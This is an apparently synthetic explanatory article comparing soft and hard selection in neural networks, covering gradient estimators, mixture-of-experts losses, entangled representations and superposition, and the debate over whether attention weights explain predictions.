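# Hard and soft selection in neural networks: ease of training, entangled representations and interpretability

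## What soft and hard selection are, and how each is trained

Soft selection and hard selection are two ways for a neural network to choose among several components when the task calls for one. The components may be segments of the input, smaller networks inside a larger one, logic gates, entries in a codebook or single connections. Soft selection runs every component and takes a weighted sum of the outputs, with positive weights that add to one. Hard selection uses one component, or a small fixed number, and gives the rest a weight of exactly zero.

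The choice between soft and hard selection affects how well a network trains. It also matters for interpretability, the study of what a trained network computes and how. A network would be far easier to study if each part did one identifiable job, and hard selection looks like a way to get such parts. However, the standard training method doesn't work with hard selection. Several workarounds exist, but each has drawbacks.

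### Weighted sums and temperature

Take n components with outputs v₁ to vₙ. A gate (or router), which is itself a part of the network, computes a score zᵢ for each component from the input. The softmax function turns the scores into weights:

wᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

and the output of soft selection is

h = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ

The temperature T sets how concentrated the weights are. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1, and about 0.98, 0.02 and 0.00 at T = 0.25. A very high temperature pushes all three weights towards one third.

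Attention, the mechanism by which language models draw on earlier words, is the best-known case. Niculae, Corro and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* as a softened table lookup. Attention returns a blend of all the values, weighted by how well each key matches the query, whereas an ordinary lookup returns only the value whose key matches best. Softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, as they also point out, so the 0.00 above is 0.0003 rounded to two decimal places.

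### Why soft selection trains easily

Networks learn by gradient descent. A loss function measures how wrong the output is. Backpropagation uses the chain rule to compute how much the loss would change if each parameter (each adjustable number in the network) changed slightly. This rate of change is the parameter's gradient. Training then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If small changes to a parameter don't affect the loss, its gradient is zero and training leaves it unchanged.

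For soft selection the gradient is easy to derive. Raising one score changes every weight, because the weights must add to one. The derivative of wⱼ with respect to its own score is wⱼ(1 − wⱼ)/T, and the derivative of any other weight wᵢ with respect to zⱼ is −wᵢwⱼ/T. Multiplying each by the matching output and adding up gives

∂h/∂zⱼ = wⱼ(vⱼ − h)/T

In *Align Forward, Adapt Backward*, Kim (2026) derives the same expression for networks of logic gates and interprets it as a competition in which components that do better than the current blend gain weight and the others lose it.

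Suppose the three components above output 4, 2 and 0, and the correct answer is 0. At T = 1 the blend is h = 3.15, and the derivatives of h with respect to the three scores are about +0.57, −0.28 and −0.28. Since h is too high, gradient descent lowers the first score and raises the other two. The third component has a weight of only 0.09, but its score rises about as much as the second's because its output is furthest from the blend. The derivative of h with respect to vⱼ is wⱼ, which is never zero, so every component also adjusts its own parameters a little on every example.

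Soft selection trains a weighted combination of all modules, so each update affects all of them. This makes it attractive, but Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues (2023) observe in *Modular Deep Learning*, a survey of networks with separable parts, that it also "limits the degree of modularity".

Lowering the temperature brings the blend closer to a single choice, but it also weakens the learning signal. At T = 0.25 the derivatives in the example shrink to about +0.15, −0.14 and −0.005. The third component, the only one with the right answer, now has a derivative about a fiftieth of its earlier size. At T = 0.1 all three derivatives are below 0.001 in magnitude. For the winner, vⱼ − h goes to zero because the blend becomes almost identical to the winner's output, and for the losers wⱼ goes to zero. Dividing by T cannot make up for this, because the losers' weights shrink exponentially. The signal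 can also fade without a low temperature if the scores drift far apart during training, since this also concentrates the weights.

### Why hard selection blocks the gradient

The simplest hard choice is the argmax, the index of the largest score:

h = vₘ, where m = argmaxᵢ zᵢ

In the example, h is 4. If the first score falls from 2 to 1.5, h stays at 4, but if it falls below 1, h jumps to 2. The output is therefore flat as the scores change, except for sudden steps. Its gradient with respect to the scores is zero on the flat stretches and undefined at the steps. The chosen component still learns normally, but the other components and the gate learn nothing, so training can't correct a poor choice. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, recall that this problem drove the field's early move from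 neurons with a hard threshold to smooth ones that backpropagation could train.

A milder form of hard selection keeps the k highest-scoring components and rescales their weights to add to one. Pfeiffer and colleagues place this top-k selection between soft and hard. With k = 2, the weights in the example become 0.73, 0.27 and 0. The softmax gradient works as before for the two components that are kept, while the third receives no gradient. With k = 1, the rescaled weight is always 1, so the gradient with respect to the scores is zero again.

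Sparsemax, which Niculae and colleagues present as an alternative to softmax, lets the number of components with nonzero weight vary. It subtracts a threshold from the scores and sets negative results to zero, so scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 become weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Its gradient is usable, but again only for components with nonzero weight.

Even with a usable gradient, a hard gate has a circular problem early in training. Pfeiffer and colleagues explain that the gate has no principled basis for choosing between modules while they are still random, and the modules do not specialise until the gate sends them consistent inputs. A module that starts slightly better can receive most of the inputs, improve by training on them, and then receive even more. This leads to collapse, where the gate uses only a few modules and the rest stay untrained. Large language models with experts need additional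 measures to spread inputs across the experts.

### Four ways round the zero gradient

Most repairs begin by making the choice random. Let the gate pick component i with probability pᵢ, equal to its softmax weight at T = 1, and write Lᵢ for the loss that results from using component i alone. Each single choice remains hard, but the expected loss

E[L] = Σᵢ pᵢLᵢ

varies smoothly with the scores. Its derivative with respect to zⱼ is pⱼ(Lⱼ − E[L]), so a component gains probability when its own loss is below the average.

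**Exact expectation.** The most direct method computes that sum in full. If the loss is half the squared error, the components with outputs 4, 2 and 0 have losses of 8, 2 and 0. The expected loss is 5.81, and the derivative for the third score is 0.09 × (0 − 5.81), or −0.52, so gradient descent raises that score. The drawback is the amount of computation, because everything downstream of the choice has to run once for each option. Three yes-or-no choices require eight runs, and twenty require more than a million. Niculae and colleagues report that the results tend to be good when computing the full sum is feasible.

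The expected loss is not the same as the loss of the soft blend. If the correct answer had been 3, an even mix of the first two components would have matched it exactly, although each alone is off by 1. Lowering the training loss by blending components that are each inaccurate alone is called hedging, and it can make a network perform poorly when it has to use a single component.

**REINFORCE.** The score-function estimator, better known as REINFORCE, samples one component and runs only that one. It rests on the identity that the derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, which gives

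∇E[L] = E[L ∇log pₘ]

where m is the sampled component. For a softmax gate, the estimate for the sampled component's own score is L(1 − pₘ), and for every other score zⱼ it is −Lpⱼ. The estimator is unbiased: averaged over many samples, it equals the true gradient. Bengio and colleagues prove this for a neuron that is randomly on or off, where the estimate is the outcome (1 or 0) minus its probability, times the loss.

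An estimate from a single sample can be far from the true derivative. In the example, the true derivative for the first score is +1.46, but one draw gives +2.68, −1.33 or 0, depending on which component is drawn. Adding 100 to every loss leaves the true derivative unchanged, since only differences between losses matter, but it changes the three possible estimates to about +36, −68 and −67. Training on such noisy estimates is slow. Practitioners therefore subtract a baseline from the loss, such as a running average of recent losses, and Niculae and colleagues advise against ever using the method without one. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) note in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* that the variance of the estimates also grows in proportion to the number of dimensions of the sample.

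REINFORCE is still used because it needs neither a gradient through the choice nor a blend of the options. Niculae and colleagues give the example of a gate that picks between two entirely different network architectures, or that writes a short program for a computer to run. Soft selection can't be used there, because half of one program and half of another don't make a program.

**Straight-through.** The straight-through estimator makes the hard choice in the forward pass, when the network computes its output, and uses the gradient of a soft choice in the backward pass:

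∂L/∂zⱼ ≈ L′(vₘ) · wⱼ(vⱼ − h̄)/T

Here h̄ is the blend that soft selection would have produced, and L′(vₘ) is the slope of the loss at the output the network actually used. A simpler version replaces the softmax part with the identity, as if the scores had passed straight through the argmax, hence the name "straight-through". *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the same name covers both a crude fixed slope and an estimator derived from a model of random on-off neurons.

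The method takes little computation and has low variance, but it is biased because it estimates the effect of choosing components that did not run by extrapolating linearly from the slope of the loss. In the example, the network outputs 4, where the slope of the loss is also 4. The method therefore estimates that switching to the third component's output of 0 would lower the loss by 16, when it would actually lower it by 8. The error would vanish if the loss were linear in the output, but this is true of few networks.

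How much this matters depends on the network. *MuProp* (2015), which proposes an unbiased alternative, reports that straight-through training works well in practice but that the alternative does significantly better on certain tasks. The difference was larger in *Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks* (2026), which simulated networks whose neurons fire at random. Test accuracy stayed below about 93% with the identity version in the hidden layer, but exceeded 98% with a different estimator in that layer and straight-through kept at the output.

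**Gumbel-softmax.** Jang and colleagues start from a known trick for drawing random choices. Take a uniform random number uᵢ between 0 and 1 for each component, compute the noise Gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ), add it to the score, and pick the largest total. This selects component i with exactly its softmax probability. Replacing the final argmax with a softmax gives a sample that is nearly a single choice but still has a gradient:

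yᵢ = exp((zᵢ + Gᵢ)/T) / Σⱼ exp((zⱼ + Gⱼ)/T)

All the randomness is now in the noise, which does not depend on the parameters, so backpropagation can pass through the scores. At a high temperature, the samples are smooth blends and the gradient varies little between samples, but it is the gradient of the wrong problem because the network is never trained on real choices. At a low temperature, the samples are close to real choices, but the gradient varies a lot. Jang and colleagues therefore start with a high temperature and lower it gradually, stopping well above zero. In one of their experiments, the temperature T never went below 0.5.

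They also propose a straight-through version, which uses a hard sample in the forward pass and the Gumbel-softmax gradient in the backward pass. Kim found that at low temperature, almost all of the gradient falls on whichever component was sampled, so an unlucky early draw reinforces itself and training can fail.

Jang and colleagues compared the methods on images of handwritten digits. They trained networks to predict the lower half of a digit from the upper half, and also trained variational autoencoders, which compress images into codes and generate images from such codes. Each network made its internal choices with either on-off units or ten-way units. Lower losses are better.

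| Task and type of unit | REINFORCE | Straight-through | Gumbel-softmax | Straight-through Gumbel-softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower half, on-off | 72.0 | 58.9 | 58.5 | 59.3 |
| Lower half, ten-way | 73.1 | 61.8 | 59.0 | 59.7 |
| Autoencoder, on-off | 112.2 | 116.0 | 105.0 | 111.5 |
| Autoencoder, ten-way | 110.6 | 110.9 | 101.5 | 107.8 |

Plain Gumbel-softmax, the only one of the four that trains on blends, came first in every row, even though every network was tested with hard selection. The networks were small and the images simple, but the result is good evidence that a soft forward pass makes optimisation easier, and that the benefit can remain after a later switch to hard selection.

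### Entangled representations, modules and superposition

A representation is the set of internal values that a network computes from an input. Researchers often describe representations in terms of factors of variation, which are the properties that differ between inputs. For pictures of fruit, these might be shape and colour.

A representation is entangled if a single unit or module carries several unrelated factors, or if one factor is spread over many units. For example, one unit's value might be roundness plus redness, and another's roundness minus redness. A later layer can recover both properties by adding or subtracting the two values, but a person who looks at either unit alone won't find a property that it stands for. *Representation Learning* (2012), an influential review, set disentangled representations as a goal for the field and asked how a network might separate objects from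 their shadows.

Disentanglement has no agreed definition beyond this intuition. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) discusses two requirements that other researchers distinguished in 2018. A representation is modular if each unit captures at most one factor, and compact if each factor is captured by only one unit. Two units that both encode only colour meet the first requirement but not the second.

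They also show that both tests mislead when the factors depend on each other, as they usually do. A unit that encodes only shape will still carry some information about colour, because things shaped like bananas are mostly yellow. To correct for this, they check whether the unit gives any further information about colour once the shape is known. The same caution applies to gates and experts. An expert that responds to legal vocabulary will probably also respond to long sentences, but that correlation alone does not make it entangled.

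A module is a part of a network that does one identifiable job and that people can study or change without touching the other parts. Pfeiffer and colleagues add that the network should reuse the module whenever that job comes up. In one of their examples, Guaraní, a South American language, has no data annotated with the grammatical links between words. Developers can still analyse Guaraní sentences by combining a module trained on Guaraní text with one trained on grammatical analysis in other languages. Specialisation is the degree to which each module handles a distinct share of the task.

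At a finer scale, researchers usually ask what a single neuron responds to. A neuron that fires only for dog snouts is monosemantic, while one that fires for both cats and cars, which have no evident connection, is polysemantic. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) report in *Toy Models of Superposition* that some neurons in the image models they had studied were monosemantic, but that such neurons seemed to be rare in large language models.

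Their explanation is superposition, in which a layer can store more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. They trained a tiny network to hold five features in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in opposite pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, in a pentagon.

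Overlapping directions make features interfere with each other. If the five directions are equally long and evenly spaced, one active feature also registers at about 0.31 of its strength on each of its two neighbours, and at −0.81 on the other two. A unit that cuts off negative values removes the negative errors, and the positive ones do little harm as long as features seldom occur together. This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, describes rare features as the natural candidates for superposition and notes that frequent ones may need directions that overlap less.

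Superposition makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable because the network has more features to represent than neurons. They can also arise without superposition. The fruit example has two units for two factors, and the units are polysemantic only because the factors do not align with individual units.

### A claim in three parts

The common view is that soft selection is easy to train but entangles representations, while hard selection keeps them separate but is hard to train. Pfeiffer and colleagues similarly say that soft routing suits ordinary gradient descent, whereas hard routing needs approximate methods but helps modules to specialise. This is plausible because a soft choice updates every component on every example, while a hard choice updates only the components it selects.

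However, this view combines claims about ease of training, separateness of modules and readability by people, and each needs its own evidence. Ease of training covers how quickly and reliably the loss falls, how good the final result is, and how much it depends on settings such as temperature. Modules are separate if removing or altering one leaves the others able to carry on with their own jobs undisturbed. A module is readable if someone can state what it does and predict correctly when it will be active.

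A network can train easily and perform well without learning to make the correct hidden choices. Niculae and colleagues describe a comparison by Mihaylova and others on a task where the experimenters knew those choices in advance. Soft methods and straight-through methods performed similarly on the task. The soft methods converged faster and depended less on their starting values, but they were worse at recovering the correct choices.

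Separate parts can also form without a hard gate. Pfeiffer and colleagues cite studies that found modular clusters of neurons in ordinary networks, which have no such selection mechanism. However, other work found that these networks tend not to reuse the same part for similar sub-tasks.

The weakest step in the argument is probably the one from separateness to readability. Some systems assign inputs to modules by a hash function, a fixed rule that scatters them arbitrarily. These modules can be perfectly separate, each with its own inputs and parameters, without having a role that a person could name. Even a module with a clear role may be hard to interpret internally, because a hard gate selects which module runs but doesn't limit how many features the module stores in overlapping directions.

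## The 1991 mixture of experts: cooperation or competition, depending on the loss

Whether soft selection leads to hedging depends on the loss. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) showed this with the mixture of experts, a system of several small networks (the experts) and a softmax gate.

Jacobs and colleagues wanted to reduce interference. When a single network learns several subtasks, the changes that help with one disturb what it has learned about the others. A gate that gives each training case to one or a few experts can confine the changes to those experts. Earlier systems trained the experts on the error of their combined output. Jacobs and colleagues argued that this works against keeping the experts separate, and they proposed two other losses without changing the gate.

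### Three losses for the same network

Let pᵢ be the gate's weight for expert i, vᵢ the expert's output and d the correct output, or target. The *blend loss* compares the target with the weighted sum of the outputs:

E = (d − Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ)²

The *average loss* compares each expert with the target separately and then averages the errors:

E = Σᵢ pᵢ(d − vᵢ)²

This is the expected loss of a random hard choice, with the squared error as each expert's loss.

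The *likelihood loss* treats each expert's output as the centre of a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a variance of one, and adds up the curves using the gate's weights. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability density that this mixture gives to the target, leaving out a constant:

E = −log Σᵢ pᵢ exp(−½(d − vᵢ)²)

If the output consists of several numbers, the squared distance replaces the squared difference in all three formulas.

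### How blending couples the experts

Under the blend loss, the derivative with respect to one expert's output is

∂E/∂vᵢ = −2pᵢ(d − Σⱼ pⱼvⱼ)

The bracket contains the error of the whole blend, so each expert learns to cancel whatever residual the others leave. When one expert changes, the residual changes for all of them. The cross-derivative measures this coupling. For two experts with scalar outputs it is

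∂²E/∂v₁∂v₂ = 2p₁p₂

which is largest when the weights are equal and vanishes only when one of them reaches zero.

Under the average loss, the derivative is −2pᵢ(d − vᵢ). No other expert's output appears in it, so the cross-derivative is zero. The experts still influence each other through the gate, because an expert that improves takes weight from the rest. But Jacobs and colleagues point out that the change in weight can't reverse the direction in which an expert learns.

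Suppose the target is 0 and two equally weighted experts output +1 and −1. The blend is 0, so the blend loss is 0 and training stops, even though each expert is wrong by 1. Outputs of +100 and −100 would also give a blend loss of 0. With outputs of +1 and −1, the average loss is 1, and its gradient moves both outputs towards 0.

Blending can also drive an expert away from the target. If the second expert outputs −3 instead, the blend is −1, and gradient descent on the blend loss raises the first expert's output above +1 to compensate. Hinton uses a picture of this situation in his lecture notes *Mixtures of Experts* to explain why averaging predictors is a bad idea.

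The choice of loss affects the gate too. With the experts' outputs fixed at +1 and −3, the blend loss reaches zero when the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so the gate stops learning there. The average loss keeps falling until the better expert has all the weight.

An exact identity connects the two losses. Writing v̄ for the blend,

Σᵢ pᵢ(d − vᵢ)² = (d − v̄)² + Σᵢ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)²

The average loss therefore equals the blend loss plus the spread of the outputs around the blend. In the example with +1 and −1, the blend loss is 0 and the spread is 1. Training on the blend loss is equivalent to training on the average loss minus the spread, so it rewards disagreement between the outputs whether or not the disagreement is useful.

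### Why the likelihood loss speeds up specialisation

Jacobs and colleagues report that the average loss works in practice but that the likelihood loss performs better. They explain the difference by comparing the gradients. For the likelihood loss,

∂E/∂vᵢ = −qᵢ(d − vᵢ), where qᵢ = pᵢ exp(−½(d − vᵢ)²) / Σⱼ pⱼ exp(−½(d − vⱼ)²)

The new weight qᵢ is the posterior probability of expert i, meaning the probability that this expert generated the target, given the target. It is computed by subtracting half of each expert's squared error from its gate score and taking the softmax again.

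Take two experts with equal weights and outputs of 2 and 3, and a target of 0. Under the average loss, the derivatives are 2 and 3, so the expert with the worse fit changes faster. Under the likelihood loss, the posteriors are about 0.92 and 0.08, which gives derivatives of 1.85 and 0.23, so the better expert changes about eight times as fast as the other. The difference between the losses matters most early in training, when the gate's weights pᵢ do not yet indicate which expert fits better.

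Which expert learns fastest depends on the size of the errors. With equal gate weights, the derivative for an expert with error r is proportional to r·exp(−½r²), which peaks at r = 1. The closest expert therefore learns fastest when all the errors are greater than 1, while the worst expert learns fastest, as it does under the average loss, when they are all less than 1.

The gate learns from the same comparison. Jacobs and Jordan show in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture* that the derivative of the loss with respect to an expert's score is pᵢ − qᵢ, so training moves the gate's weights towards the posteriors. In the example, the first expert's weight moves from 0.5 towards 0.92. Small early advantages therefore reinforce themselves, as they do in collapse, but here they also lead the experts to specialise.

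The likelihood loss brings back some direct coupling between experts, because each posterior depends on every expert's output. The cross-derivative for two experts is q₁q₂(d − v₁)(d − v₂). But the posterior only scales an expert's derivative and is never negative, so each expert still moves towards the target.

The two competitive losses also differ when the input doesn't determine the answer. Hinton's example is a forecast of the Canadian dollar for the day after a referendum in Quebec, when it will probably be worth around 70 cents or 75 cents, depending on the result. The average loss prevents the experts from cancelling each other's errors, but if both values are equally likely, it is lowest when every expert in use predicts 72.5 cents, a value that nobody expects. The likelihood loss is about 3.1 for that solution and about 0.7 when one expert predicts 70 and another predicts 75, so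 it favours keeping the two possibilities separate.

All three losses use the same softmax gate, which ordinary gradient descent trains without the workarounds that a hard choice requires. The competitive losses separate the experts because they combine the experts' errors, or the probabilities the experts give to the target, rather than their outputs. The same three losses apply to attention, with segments of the input in place of experts.

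### The vowel experiments

Jacobs and colleagues tested the likelihood loss on four vowels. Each recording was represented by its first two formants, which are resonant frequencies of the vocal tract. The speakers were 75 men, women and children, 50 for training and 25 for testing. The vowels formed two overlapping pairs, one of which was the vowels in "heed" and "hid".

Each expert could separate classes only with a straight line. Jacobs and colleagues compared the mixtures with single networks that had one hidden layer and roughly as many parameters. They ran every system 25 times and stopped each run when the average squared error on the training data fell to 0.08. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

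| System | Correct in training | Correct in testing | Average epochs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 experts | 88% | 90% | 1,124 | 23 |
| 8 experts | 88% | 90% | 1,083 | 12 |
| Single network, 6 hidden units | 88% | 90% | 2,209 | 83 |
| Single network, 12 hidden units | 88% | 90% | 2,435 | 124 |

The mixtures needed about half as many epochs. The equal accuracy means little, because all the systems stopped at the same error and small shifts in the decision lines didn't change which vowels were misclassified. Jacobs and colleagues used plain gradient descent with a fixed step size, chosen for each system after a limited search, so a better optimiser might change the ratio.

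"Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts" also plots how the experts' decision lines moved during training. At first the gate weighted all experts equally, and every line moved toward the best single line for all four vowels. Once an expert happened to receive more error from one pair of vowels than from the other, the lines began to diverge. In one run with eight experts, one expert came to handle the "heed" and "hid" pair. Two others shared the second pair, and together their straight lines approximated its slightly curved boundary. The remaining five had weights of effectively zero on every case. In every run, only two or three experts remained in use.

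Nowlan and Hinton (1991), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, extended the work to ten vowels from 75 speakers. Using the two formants alone, the mixtures misclassified 13.9% of the training data and the single networks 21.8%. On speakers outside the training data, the errors were 15.1% and 23.3%. The single networks did worse on their own training data than the mixtures did on new speakers, so overfitting can't explain the gap. Size may explain part of it. In one comparison, which gave the gate extra information about the speaker, the mixture started with almost 3,600 parameters and the single network had about 1,200. However, many experts in the mixtures ended up with negligible weight.

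After training, the differentiable gate made almost hard choices, nearly always giving one expert a weight close to 1. Some of these choices were easy to interpret. In every simulation with formants alone, a single expert handled all four front vowels, which speakers produce with the tongue towards the front of the mouth. Several experts shared the back vowels, and not always in the same way.

The division also depended on what information the gate received. In another version, Nowlan and Hinton gave the gate only the speaker's identity and the experts only the formants. In a typical run, one expert received 84% of the men and a second received 87% of the children, while the women were spread over several experts.

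Jacobs and Jordan found a similarly clear division on a task with a simulated retina. The system had to report either which of nine objects was present or which of nine positions it was in. One of the three experts had no hidden layer, which was enough for the position task but not for the object task. In every simulation, this expert learned the position task and one of the larger experts learned the object task. However, the gate's only input was a signal identifying the current task, so the system didn't have to learn that there were two tasks.

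### Later tests of the coupling argument

The vowel experiments compared mixtures with single networks, but didn't compare the likelihood loss with the blend loss on the same experts. They are therefore better evidence for the architecture than for the explanation of why it works.

Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023) tested this more directly in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*. They studied ensembles, groups of networks whose outputs are averaged with fixed weights, so no gate could affect the outcome. On four regression datasets, they gradually changed the loss from the average loss to the blend loss. Close to the pure blend loss, the spread of the outputs rose sharply, often far above the ensemble's error. About half of the spread came from constant offsets, where one network was always too high and another always too low.

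They then removed some networks at random after training. This did little harm to most ensembles, but it greatly increased the error of those trained on the blend loss or a similar loss. Networks that depend on each other this much are not separate modules, even though each has its own parameters.

Classification changes the picture. If each expert outputs class probabilities and the loss is the negative logarithm of the blended probability of the correct class, the blend loss becomes

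E = −log Σᵢ pᵢPᵢ(correct class)

which has the same form as the likelihood loss. Opposite errors can't cancel here because probabilities are never negative, and an expert always lowers the loss by giving more probability to the correct class.

A loss of this kind still doesn't guarantee a sensible division of labour. Krishnamurthy, Watkins and Gärtner (2023), in *Improving Expert Specialization in Mixture of Experts*, trained the gate and experts together on the blended class probabilities. With five experts and ten handwritten digits, the gate used only three experts. When the dataset combined images of digits and clothing, one expert handled some of each. Yet the gate's choices were nearly hard. In a larger run on digits, their average entropy was 0.092 bits per image, roughly that of a 99% to 1% split between two experts.

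Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested whether a better division existed by training each expert on two digits, freezing the experts and training a gate to choose between them. They then froze that gate and trained new experts with it. The test error was 0.08, compared with 0.12 for new experts trained with a gate from ordinary joint training. On the mixture of digits and clothing, the errors were 0.10 and 0.15. So a better division existed and the gate could represent it, but joint training settled early on a worse one and then reinforced it.

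Developers still often choose the blend loss. *Optimizing Mixture of Experts using Dynamic Recompilations* (2022) describes it as more common and easier to add to existing software, but reports better results with the average loss. In *A Multi-task Mixture of Experts Framework for Malware Classification*, Jithin S., Anvin Mariya P. B. and colleagues (2026) examined all three losses. They chose the average loss for identical experts because it was stable, and the likelihood loss for experts of different designs.

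### Can training recover the right experts?

A good loss can still have bad local optima, solutions that no small change improves. In *Learning in Gated Neural Networks*, Makkuva, Kannan and colleagues (2019) note that gradient descent is known to get stuck in them when training mixtures of experts. To avoid this, they use one loss for the experts and a different one for the gate.

*Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (Candocia, Varma and Davenport, 2026) proved that gradient-based training of the gate and experts together can succeed on a likelihood loss. The proof covers linear experts whose inputs come from well-separated clusters. If the data come from m true experts of similar frequency, the model needs on the order of m log m experts, so that random initialization places at least one in each cluster. In the paper's experiments, training seldom succeeded when m was large and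 the model had only m experts.

The idle experts in the vowel experiments are therefore not necessarily a sign of failure. Collapse onto a few experts is a failure only if the task needs more of them, and spare experts can help training find a good division even if the finished system doesn't need them. When Candocia and colleagues fitted 16 experts to data from six, the gate ended up using the equivalent of 6.09 equally used experts, and they could remove the rest without losing accuracy. Adding a strong penalty for uneven use spread the work over more experts, but the share of successful runs fell from 100% to between 25% and 45%.

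A mixture that predicts well may still have the wrong experts. *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) shows that when similar experts are active on the same input, changes in their outputs and weights can partly cancel, which makes each expert hard to determine from the data. When all k experts are active, the paper's general upper bound on the error in recovering an expert grows as Δ^−(2k−2), where Δ is the smallest difference between two experts. With four experts, halving Δ multiplies the bound by 64. If the gate activates only two of the four, the factor can be as low as 4, and if it activates one, the bound no longer depends on Δ. These are upper bounds, and with hard selection they apply only to inputs on which the expert is active. They also assume that training finds the best possible fit, which a hard gate makes more difficult.

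The competitive losses of 1991 avoid that difficulty by running every expert on every case, because they require each expert's own error. This takes little computation with eight linear experts whose outputs are the final answer. An expert in the middle of a deep network has no target of its own, so measuring its error raises the same problem as computing the exact expectation, where the amount of computation multiplies with every further choice. Large language models with experts instead run a few experts at each layer and blend their outputs, so the selected experts can again compensate for each other's errors.

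## Soft and hard attention on a task with one relevant segment

In attention, the components are segments of the input, such as regions of an image or words in a text. *Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) tried soft and hard attention in the same image captioning system. An image network turned each picture into 196 vectors, one for each cell of a 14 × 14 grid, and a second network wrote the caption word by word. Before each word, a gate weighted the cells. The caption network then received either a weighted blend of the 196 vectors (soft attention) or one vector drawn at random according to the weights (hard attention).

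Xu and colleagues trained soft attention with ordinary backpropagation. For hard attention, they used REINFORCE with a running average as the baseline and a term that rewarded spread-out weights. They also replaced the sampled vector with the soft blend for about half of the images, which made training more robust. On BLEU-4, a score based on the four-word sequences that a caption shares with human captions, hard attention scored slightly higher than soft attention on all three datasets (21.3 against 19.5, 19.9 against 19.1, and 25.0 against 24.3). On METEOR, which also measures the match with human captions, hard attention scored clearly higher only on the smallest dataset and scored lower on the largest.

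The weights also seemed to explain the captions. Laid over the picture as a heat map, they often highlighted the object the network was naming. *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2022) later measured this for a captioning model of the same design, which was trained without bounding boxes. Whenever the model wrote a word such as "dog", the paper compared the model's weights with the dog's bounding box in the dataset. The average cosine similarity, which would be 1 for a perfect match, was 0.54, compared with 0.24 for 20 cells picked at random.

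### The dispute over attention as explanation

A heat map can highlight a plausible region of an image even if the prediction doesn't depend on that region. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested for this kind of dependence in text models, mostly networks that read a sentence in both directions before applying soft attention. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

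Neither held consistently. On a set of film reviews, the rank correlation between the attention weights and the gradient of the output with respect to each word averaged only 0.37. Shuffling the weights at random often left the prediction almost unchanged. Jain and Wallace also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but gave nearly the same output. For one negative review, the model had put much of its weight on "waste", but the prediction was the same with most of the weight on "was".

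They suspected that the problem arose before the attention step. The vector at each position already contains information about the whole sentence when the gate computes its weights, so a high weight at the position of "waste" may reflect information from other words. When they replaced the reading network with a simple layer that processes each word separately, the correlation on the film reviews rose to about 0.65.

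Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the alternative attention weights came from a separate search for each review, not from a trained model. They therefore trained whole models to match the original predictions while moving their attention weights away from the original ones. This worked, though the effect was smaller. On the film reviews, the distance between the two sets of weights reached 0.41 out of a possible 0.69, and the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, stayed at about 0.90.

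The original weights did better in their other test. They trained a simple network that processed each word in isolation and combined the results using fixed weights. On the film reviews it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with adversarial ones. The original weights therefore held information about which words matter, even if other weights could have produced the same predictions.

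Wiegreffe and Pinter also froze the full model's attention weights at equal values. On a dataset of news articles, the score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the weights could explain little on that dataset. They concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether an explanation must be faithful to the model's computation or only plausible to a person. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that developers who want faithful importance scores should use methods designed to compute them. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, predicts that the debate will not end soon.

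Jain and Wallace described hard attention as a promising alternative, because a model that reads only the selected words must base its output on them. Their datasets couldn't show whether hard attention learns to select the right words, since nobody knew for certain which words a good model should rely on.

### A task with a known relevant segment

Pandey and colleagues designed a task in which each input consists of m segments in random order. One segment, the foreground, determines the label, and the others are background, drawn without regard to the label. The training data contain the inputs and labels but not the position of the foreground. The experimenters know this position, so they can check afterwards whether a model focused on the foreground.

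The model consists of a focus model, which acts as the gate and scores each segment separately, and a classifier, which assigns one of C labels to the resulting blend of segments.

High accuracy did not reliably indicate that the model focused on the foreground. In one example with three classes and nine segments, the trained focus model scored the foreground above the background for two classes and below it for the third. When the third class was present, the blend was mostly background, and the classifier learned to give such blends the third label. The combined model was 100% accurate, but the focus model gave the foreground the highest score in only about 67% of cases. Gradient descent did not find a simple model that would have had perfect focus and accuracy. In another example, the classifier was powerful enough to label an equal average of all nine segments, so the focus model had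 little left to learn.

### Three losses for attention

Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2023), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks*, used this task to study how the choice of loss affects the focus. Let aⱼ be the weight of segment xⱼ, and P(y | x) the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label y when it receives x. The three losses are

soft: −log P(y | Σⱼ aⱼxⱼ)

hard: −Σⱼ aⱼ log P(y | xⱼ)

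marginal likelihood: −log Σⱼ aⱼP(y | xⱼ)

They correspond to the blend, average and likelihood losses of 1991, except that soft attention blends the segments before the classifier processes them. Like the average loss, the hard loss varies smoothly with the scores, so any difficulty in training with it is not caused by the zero gradient of an argmax. After training, the hard model uses only the segment with the highest score.

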